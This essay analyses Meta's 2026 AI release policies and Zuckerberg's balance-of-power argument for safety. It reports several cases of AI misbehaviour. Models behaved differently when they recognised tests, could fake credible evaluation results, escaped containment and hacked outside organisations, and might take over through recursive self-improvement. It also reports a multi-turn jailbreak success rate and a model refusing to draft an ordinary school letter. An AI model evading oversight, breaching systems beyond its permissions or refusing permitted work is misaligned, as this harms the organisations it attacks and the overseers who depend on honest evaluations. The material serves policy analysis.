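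Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) welcomed Meta's admission that some models might be too dangerous to release, but noted that the company had already promised at an international summit in Seoul to set such limits. Meta still firmly advocated openness, writing in its announcement of the framework that open sourcing AI "is not optional; it is essential" (quoted in TechRadar's *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky*).

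In April 2026 Meta replaced these rules with Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which added loss of control to the list of catastrophic risks. After tests on a version without safeguards, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk give the model one of three ratings:

- *Moderate or lower* means that the model could not substantially contribute to any of the catastrophes on Meta's list.
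- *High* means that deploying it could do so, for example by helping a small group with little training to make a known biological weapon.
- *Critical* means that even continuing to develop it could do so, or that deploying it would uniquely enable a catastrophe and no safeguard would prevent this.

Meta may deploy a model rated high or critical only if safeguards reduce the remaining risk to moderate or lower. Wang, the chief AI officer, has the final say on deployment, so he judges the safety of models his own division builds. In August 2026, however, Zuckerberg announced that Meta's board would get a new power over releases.

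The April framework is stricter in one respect than the test Moonshot used for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Meta compares the danger from its model with what people could do without any general-purpose AI, so a rival's release of a dangerous open model doesn't lower the risk rating of Meta's next one.

Under this framework, Meta rated the first Muse Spark high for chemical and biological risk before safeguards, because Meta could not rule out that the model would help someone make a weapon. It rated cyber risk and loss of control moderate or lower. On CyBench, a set of hacking challenges, Muse Spark solved 65.4%, compared with 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6.

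The results on loss of control are less reassuring than the rating. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Muse Spark identified tests as tests more often than any model it had examined before. Meta found signs that this had changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which affected the decision to launch. Meta also acknowledged that a sufficiently sophisticated model could make its test results look credible, and that behavioural tests alone could not rule this out.

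To limit chemical and biological risk, Meta trained Muse Spark to refuse dangerous requests, detected persistent misuse and monitored suspicious users. It concluded that these measures reduced the risk to an acceptable level for a model inside the Meta AI assistant. That conclusion would not hold for open weights, because Meta could not monitor their use and users could train the model to stop refusing. Even with the refusals in place, an automated attacker that adapted its requests over several turns got Muse Spark to break Meta's content rules 44.6% of the time.

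Meta nevertheless released the weights of a later version, Muse Spark Open, six months afterwards. It said the model had extra safety training and met the thresholds of its current rules, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which Meta had also done for the first Muse Spark, might explain part of the change, because users cannot reverse it as easily as safety training. The most important evidence would be a test in which experts try to remove the safety training and then measure what the model can do. On the day of the release, Meta promised a full evaluation report "soon". It would have been better to publish the report first, because nobody can recall the weights after release.

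### Safety or commercial interest

Meta's decision to keep Muse Wonder closed reveals little about why it closes models. The most capable model is usually both the most dangerous to release and the most valuable to sell, so a company would keep it closed whether it cared about safety or profit. Meta's other releases are better evidence of its reasons.

The safety explanation has some support. Zuckerberg stated his condition to Patel and Meta published its first framework before the company had a serious business selling access to models. The high rating for chemical and biological risk was a good reason to keep Muse Spark closed in April. Releasing Muse Wonder openly would also have added far more to what attackers could already download than releasing Muse Spark Open did. Lambert ranks Muse Wonder close to the best closed models from OpenAI and Google, whereas Chinese models stronger than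 Muse Spark Open were already public.

But Meta's own tests weaken the case for the April decision. On questions about the hardest steps in making a biological weapon, Muse Spark scored 50.0 and the best of three unnamed open models scored 56.3. On the practical execution of an attack, both scored 92.0. Muse Spark did better only on chemical weapons, by 66.7 to 53.3. Releasing it openly would probably have added fairly little danger, even if, under its framework, Meta is supposed to disregard other developers' models.

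By Meta's own analysis, fear of losing control of AI also doesn't explain why the company keeps weights closed. In its April framework, Meta treats loss of control as about equally likely with any kind of deployment, including internal use. If loss of control was one of the "novel safety concerns" Zuckerberg had in mind, withholding the weights would do little about it.

The commercial explanation fits more of Meta's record. Meta now sells access to its models, which it did not do when it gave Llama away. According to *Muse Wonder* (2026), Meta offers the model through its API and its coding product, and the Full version only to subscribers. TMTPost's *Meta推出新模型Muse Wonder，扎克伯格称跻身AI前沿*, a Chinese report on the launch, gives prices of up to $200 a month. If Meta gave the weights away, other companies could sell the same service for less.

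The revenue limit in the licence supports the same conclusion, since it lets Meta demand payment from companies that make money with its model but does nothing to stop a terrorist or a hacker. Lambert notes that other developers use such limits to get a share of what hosting companies earn. European law also gives Meta little reason to open its best models because, as Constantin explains, the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models doesn't cover any model the Act classes as a systemic risk.

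Some of the evidence for commercial motives is weaker. Meta's shares rose about 4% on the day of the Muse Wonder launch, according to AsiaOne's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), but investors may simply have liked a strong model. TMTPost took the launch as a sign that open models were no longer a priority for Meta, but three days later Meta released its largest open model since Llama 4. Other companies now sell access to Muse Spark Open in competition with Meta's own API, which Meta might not have allowed if it cared only about revenue from its models.

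Meta opened version 1.2 three days after it had a much better model to sell, as one would expect if it gives models away once they have lost most of their commercial value. But Wang had announced the plan in August, according to Lambert, and Meta may have needed the two months for safety training. Zuckerberg's remarks fit either explanation. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* reports that in September he criticised laboratories that train advanced models and do not release them, but added, "It’s not that everything we do is open source either". By "releasing" he now meant letting people use a model, which Meta can do while keeping the weights private.

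Commercial interest probably explains more of what Meta did in 2026, although the chemical and biological rating was a real obstacle to opening the first Muse Spark. Muse Spark 1.3 could provide a better test of Meta's motives. If Meta opens it soon after launching a successor to Muse Wonder, without evidence that its risk has fallen, then Meta is opening models because it has stronger closed ones. If Meta keeps it closed after it has lost most of its commercial value, and publishes a risk rating that justifies this, Zuckerberg's promise to be careful will have kept the model from rivals and developers without earning Meta any money. Meta could also settle much of the question now by publishing how Muse Wonder would rate as an open model. A rating of moderate or lower would mean that Meta's safety rules allow it to release the weights.

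## The 2026 essay on balance of power as the basis of safety

Zuckerberg made his fullest case for distributing powerful AI in the summer of 2026, while Meta's best models were still closed. The Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) reported that the *Wall Street Journal* ran an op-ed by him on 28 July. He also gave an interview to the *New York Times*. *Mark Zuckerberg Slams AI Rivals Over Controlled Development* (2026), a news agency's account of the interview, reported that he called for "realism" instead of other laboratories' talk of doom. He doubted that anyone could build a single AI and make it benevolent through "some idealized form of alignment", and said it was "literally impossible" for one system to be aligned with everyone at once.

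Zuckerberg developed the point in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a 6,500-word essay dated 10 August. According to *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto* (Heath, 2026), he published it then because Meta believed it was close to having much stronger models, and he wanted people to understand his values first.

### The case for many superintelligences

Zuckerberg argues that because people disagree, whoever aligns a single superintelligence has to favour some people's values over others', so it could never be benevolent to everyone. He thinks more research won't help, because the conflict is between people. He would rather copy democracies and markets, where people and institutions with competing interests check one another. Safety would then come from a balance of power, achieved by giving everyone a superintelligence. He told Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) that centralisation worried him more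 than any of the specific risks others were discussing.

Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when wrong on the merits. If everyone had one, he argues, courts would be fairer than they are now, when one side can often afford better representation. Likewise, if only one person had a superintelligent hacker, that person could break into almost any computer system, but if everyone had one, people would use them to repair their systems.

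The court example works because a judge whom neither side controls applies the same rules to both. It also assumes that both sides have equally good lawyers, which Zuckerberg doesn't plan to provide. Meta would give everyone a free version and sell extra computing power by auction, so a rich litigant could still buy a better lawyer than a poor litigant could. The poor litigant might be far better off than today but still lose because the other side could spend more.

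His premise about disagreement is true, but it isn't enough to support his conclusion. People who fear an AI catastrophe want a machine that leaves humanity alive and in charge, and almost everybody shares that value, even if they disagree about taxes or schooling. They also worry that developers can't reliably make a very capable system pursue any chosen goal. That problem is the same whether a company or a user chooses the goal.

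Zuckerberg also applies the theory to jobs. Critics of the 2025 memo, including former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, whom Futurism quoted, expected employers to automate jobs anyway. Zuckerberg now answers that computing power will always be finite, so people will use it for valuable inventions before they use it to replace workers. This may preserve jobs but not wages. An employer has little reason to pay a worker more than it would cost to have AI do the same job, and that cost would fall sharply if AI became 100 times more efficient, as Zuckerberg supposes later in the essay.

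### Computer security and biology

Zuckerberg wants defenders to have an advantage over attackers. Both would have mostly the same models, but defenders would have more computing power and sometimes better models, an idea he had sketched in the 2024 letter. He expects superintelligence to eventually make most of the world's code verifiably secure. This is plausible because a program has a finite number of flaws, and AI can help both find and repair them.

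The problem is the years before that. Releasing a strong model to everyone helps both attackers and defenders find flaws faster, but an attacker can use a flaw as soon as the model finds it, while a defender has to wait for a maintainer to write a fix and for thousands of organisations to install it.

As evidence for his side, Zuckerberg cites Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. The site relied on such models to patch its systems after a break-in that July. This is a fair example of open models helping a defender, although the help came after the attack.

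Zuckerberg concedes some of the problem in his near-term proposals. He wants laboratories to give the US government checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, along with engineers who can use them to secure critical systems before the finished model comes out. This would give defenders a head start without delaying the release. But a checkpoint may lack abilities that appear later in training, and a hospital or small business would get no head start. The plan also gives the state early use of the most powerful AI, which is in tension with Zuckerberg's wish for a balance that favours individuals over government.

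He opposes most delays because he writes that slowing American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models race ahead. He accepts that taking more time may be safer when America's lead is longer. A fixed review period would do less damage than he implies. If every model waited a month before release, the public would always be a month behind, but the laboratories could train the next model in the meantime, so the delays wouldn't add up. Some of his own staff wanted to go further. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* notes that Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, was among more than 1,100 employees of AI companies who asked the US government in July to develop a framework for slowing AI development.

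The theory fits biology much less well. Even if everyone knew how to make a pathogen, that wouldn't make anyone immune to it. A vaccine takes time to test and manufacture, however quickly an AI designs it. Zuckerberg is humbler here than in the rest of the essay. He notes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. He proposes tighter control of physical materials and faster approval of treatments, and says that "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge", society should adjust.

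The historical record doesn't show whether attacks have been rare because few people had the motive or because few had the skill, which AI supplies. Controlling materials is sensible, but it protects people only if governments do it before the dangerous model is public, and Zuckerberg doesn't make release conditional on it. Platformer's Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, objects that Zuckerberg never explains how he would handle a harm that people can't learn from and correct, such as an engineered pandemic. The objection is sound, and it is strongest for open weights because nobody could withdraw the model by the time the first harm appeared.

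### Adoption as proof of alignment

Zuckerberg redefines alignment to fit his theory. He writes that most laboratories use it to enforce a central set of values, and gives the example of a leading model that refused to help draft a letter to prospective parents at a school on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. Meta would instead align each agent with its user's goals, within legal and safety limits. He argues that people won't trust an agent with sensitive tasks if it works against them, so a company must solve alignment before billions will adopt its agents. He also argues the converse, that if billions of people are using and scrutinising these agents, there is "by definition" a solution for aligning them to people's interests.

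The complaint about the school letter is a good one. Adoption is evidence that an agent serves its users only if they would notice an agent that worked against them and stop using it. Facebook had 2 billion users by 2017, but that did not prove it served their interests. Platformer points out that Meta is now legally a public nuisance in New Mexico because of the dangers its platforms pose to children.

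Billions of users would expose common faults quickly, and companies that ignored them would lose customers. No laboratory can reproduce this advantage of wide use. But users are poor at detecting rare faults, and they have almost no chance of catching a system that behaves well until it would gain from misbehaving. Meta had admitted in April that a sufficiently sophisticated model could make its own test results look credible, and users have fewer means of catching such a model than Meta's testers do.

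A user's satisfaction is also weak evidence of how an agent affects everyone else. An agent that helps its owner cheat strangers is well aligned by Zuckerberg's definition unless the legal and safety limits stop it. Someone has to choose those limits, so the approach still depends on a central set of values, though a smaller one.

### The balance under recursive self-improvement

Zuckerberg sees that RSI could destroy the balance he relies on. He imagines a self-improving AI that finds ways to get 100 times more intelligence out of each gigawatt. A system with a small fraction of the world's computing power could then outmatch everyone else combined and become the single superintelligence he fears.

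Take the world's compute as 100 units and let the self-improving system run on 2 of them. After the improvement those 2 units do the work of 200, while everyone else still has 98. More generally, if the system has a share *s* of the world's compute and becomes *k* times more efficient, it outweighs the rest when

*k* × *s* > 1 − *s*, or *s* > 1 / (*k* + 1).

With *k* at 100, the tipping point is 1/101, just under 1%. Several companies own far more than that. *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* (Goodman, 2026) cites an estimate that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle together own more than 70% of the world's AI compute, an average of over 17% each. In Zuckerberg's example, a company with 17% could tip the balance by giving its self-improving system about 6% of its machines. Goodman criticizes Zuckerberg for attacking the concentration of models but passing over the concentration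 of the hardware they run on.

His remedy is that Meta, other laboratories and cloud companies should build enough compute to stay competitive in RSI while committing "the significant majority" to people's own goals. Whether this works depends on something he doesn't spell out, which is how much of the gain in efficiency reaches the systems that serve people. If those systems become *m* times more efficient, people keep the larger share of effective compute when

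*m* × (1 − *s*) > *k* × *s*.

Suppose that 80% of the world's compute serves people and 20% goes to recursive self-improvement (RSI). If the self-improving systems keep the hundredfold efficiency gain to themselves, people have 80 units of effective compute against 2,000, but if everyone gets the whole gain, people have 8,000 against 2,000. The two sides are equal when people's systems get a 25-fold gain, which makes them a quarter as efficient as the self-improving systems, or two doublings behind. Zuckerberg could fairly reply that AI companies already copy innovations within months, as he says elsewhere in the essay. But if efficiency doubled every month, a lag of more than two months would leave people with less effective compute than the self-improving systems.

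The calculation also counts any compute that runs people's agents as belonging to people. If the self-improving system designs the models behind those agents and gives them its own goals, much of the 80% may end up serving that system instead of people. Zuckerberg accepts that an AI engaged in RSI will direct its own goals, and he doesn't consider this harmful in itself as long as the balance holds. He suggests that the balance might also hold if several laboratories reached RSI at about the same time, but he admits that nobody can count on the resulting systems being benevolent.

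If a self-improving AI shows signs of harmful behaviour, Zuckerberg wants the laboratories to coordinate and adjust. Yet he describes AI as probably the most competitive industry in history and says that any laboratory that won't devote substantial compute to recursive self-improvement will fall behind. Musk used the same reasoning in 2017 to argue that companies couldn't slow down without a regulator. Zuckerberg recognises this problem but proposes no binding solution.

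### The hacking incidents of summer 2026

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to pause advanced AI, doubted that Meta or anyone else could control something far smarter than people. He pointed to recent cases of AI models, including Meta's, hacking other companies (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

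Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives a first-hand account of some of these cases. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test through a previously unknown flaw and got into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm, Irregular, had left a connection open. One model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest one stopped.

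Meta disclosed its own incident on 5 August, five days before the essay. Irregular had again left internet access open by mistake, and the firm said the model had not escaped from a sandbox (a sealed test environment), according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester saw "an alarming pattern of malicious behavior" across the companies. In a letter to Zuckerberg, published by her office (2026), she asked who at Meta could approve tests with reduced safeguards and whether any Meta model had got into outside systems before.

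"Malicious" is too strong a word for the Claude incidents, at least on Anthropic's account, since the models were attempting the task their testers had set. These cases, like Meta's, mainly show that companies fail at containment. OpenAI's case better supports Aguirre's argument because its models broke out of a test meant to contain them.

Zuckerberg's best reply is that careful laboratories failed to contain these models, so it is safer to strengthen everyone's defences than to trust a few companies to keep control. The incidents give that reply limited support. Of the three organisations that Claude broke into, the two that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed. Anthropic also says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the attacks, and people who download open weights can run a model without such safeguards.

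### Who would hold the power

Some critics agree with Zuckerberg about openness but distrust Meta. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, told Chan and Ortutay that open AI would help protect voting systems and public benefits from hackers. But he said that if everyone used systems designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, even if those systems were fully open. Zuckerberg could answer that he wants several laboratories whose models have different values, and that he opposes restrictions on foreign open models, including those that compete with Meta's.

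He is less consistent about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. He defends it on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Two months later, Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open left it unclear whether developers could safely distil that model.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long argued for decentralised AI, raised a deeper objection. According to Shimabukuro (2026), he distinguishes a balance of power among a system's users from a balance of power over the system itself. If all the agents run on Meta's machines under Meta's licences, their users may be able to check one another but not Meta. Open weights solve this problem only for people who run a model themselves, and most of the billions Zuckerberg hopes to reach will probably use Meta's app. He promises them a private mode in which even Meta can't see their information, but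 that gives them no say over the model.

Zuckerberg wrote that neither he nor anyone else should be the "sole decision-maker" on how superintelligence is deployed. Meta's independent directors will therefore approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. This improves on the April framework, which left the final decision to Wang. *The Man Who Cannot Be Overruled* (2026), a blog post, objects that Zuckerberg argues against concentrated power while holding so much of it. He controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes through shares that carry ten votes each, so he can replace directors who displease him.

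In his defence, Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta is "founder-controlled" and noted that the heads of other frontier laboratories also have extensive authority over releases. Even if directors couldn't outvote him, they could embarrass him by resigning over a safety dispute. The board's narrow remit is a larger weakness. Zuckerberg says the most dangerous course would be for laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, yet the power he announced for the board covers only models that Meta releases, not models it keeps or how much compute it gives to recursive self-improvement.

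### Wang's warning

Wang sounded more worried than Zuckerberg on 22 November 2026, just after an Anthropic employee said that he had used Claude to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Wang wrote on X that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" or over a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than people in every field, as Giella (2026) reported in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*. He rejected the idea that such an outcome was inevitable and said that society should not accept a "handover" to AI.

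In a later reply, Wang said that Zuckerberg had called on all laboratories, including Meta, to use "the vast majority of compute" to serve people rather than for RSI. That matches the essay, although Zuckerberg had also wanted enough compute for RSI to keep Meta competitive. Wang's second fear is harder to reconcile with the essay. If people can't control one system that far beyond them, giving everybody such a system helps only if the systems check one another on people's behalf, which would require them to be aligned already. Even if 90% of compute served people, they would be outmatched in Zuckerberg's own example unless their systems became at least 11 times more efficient.
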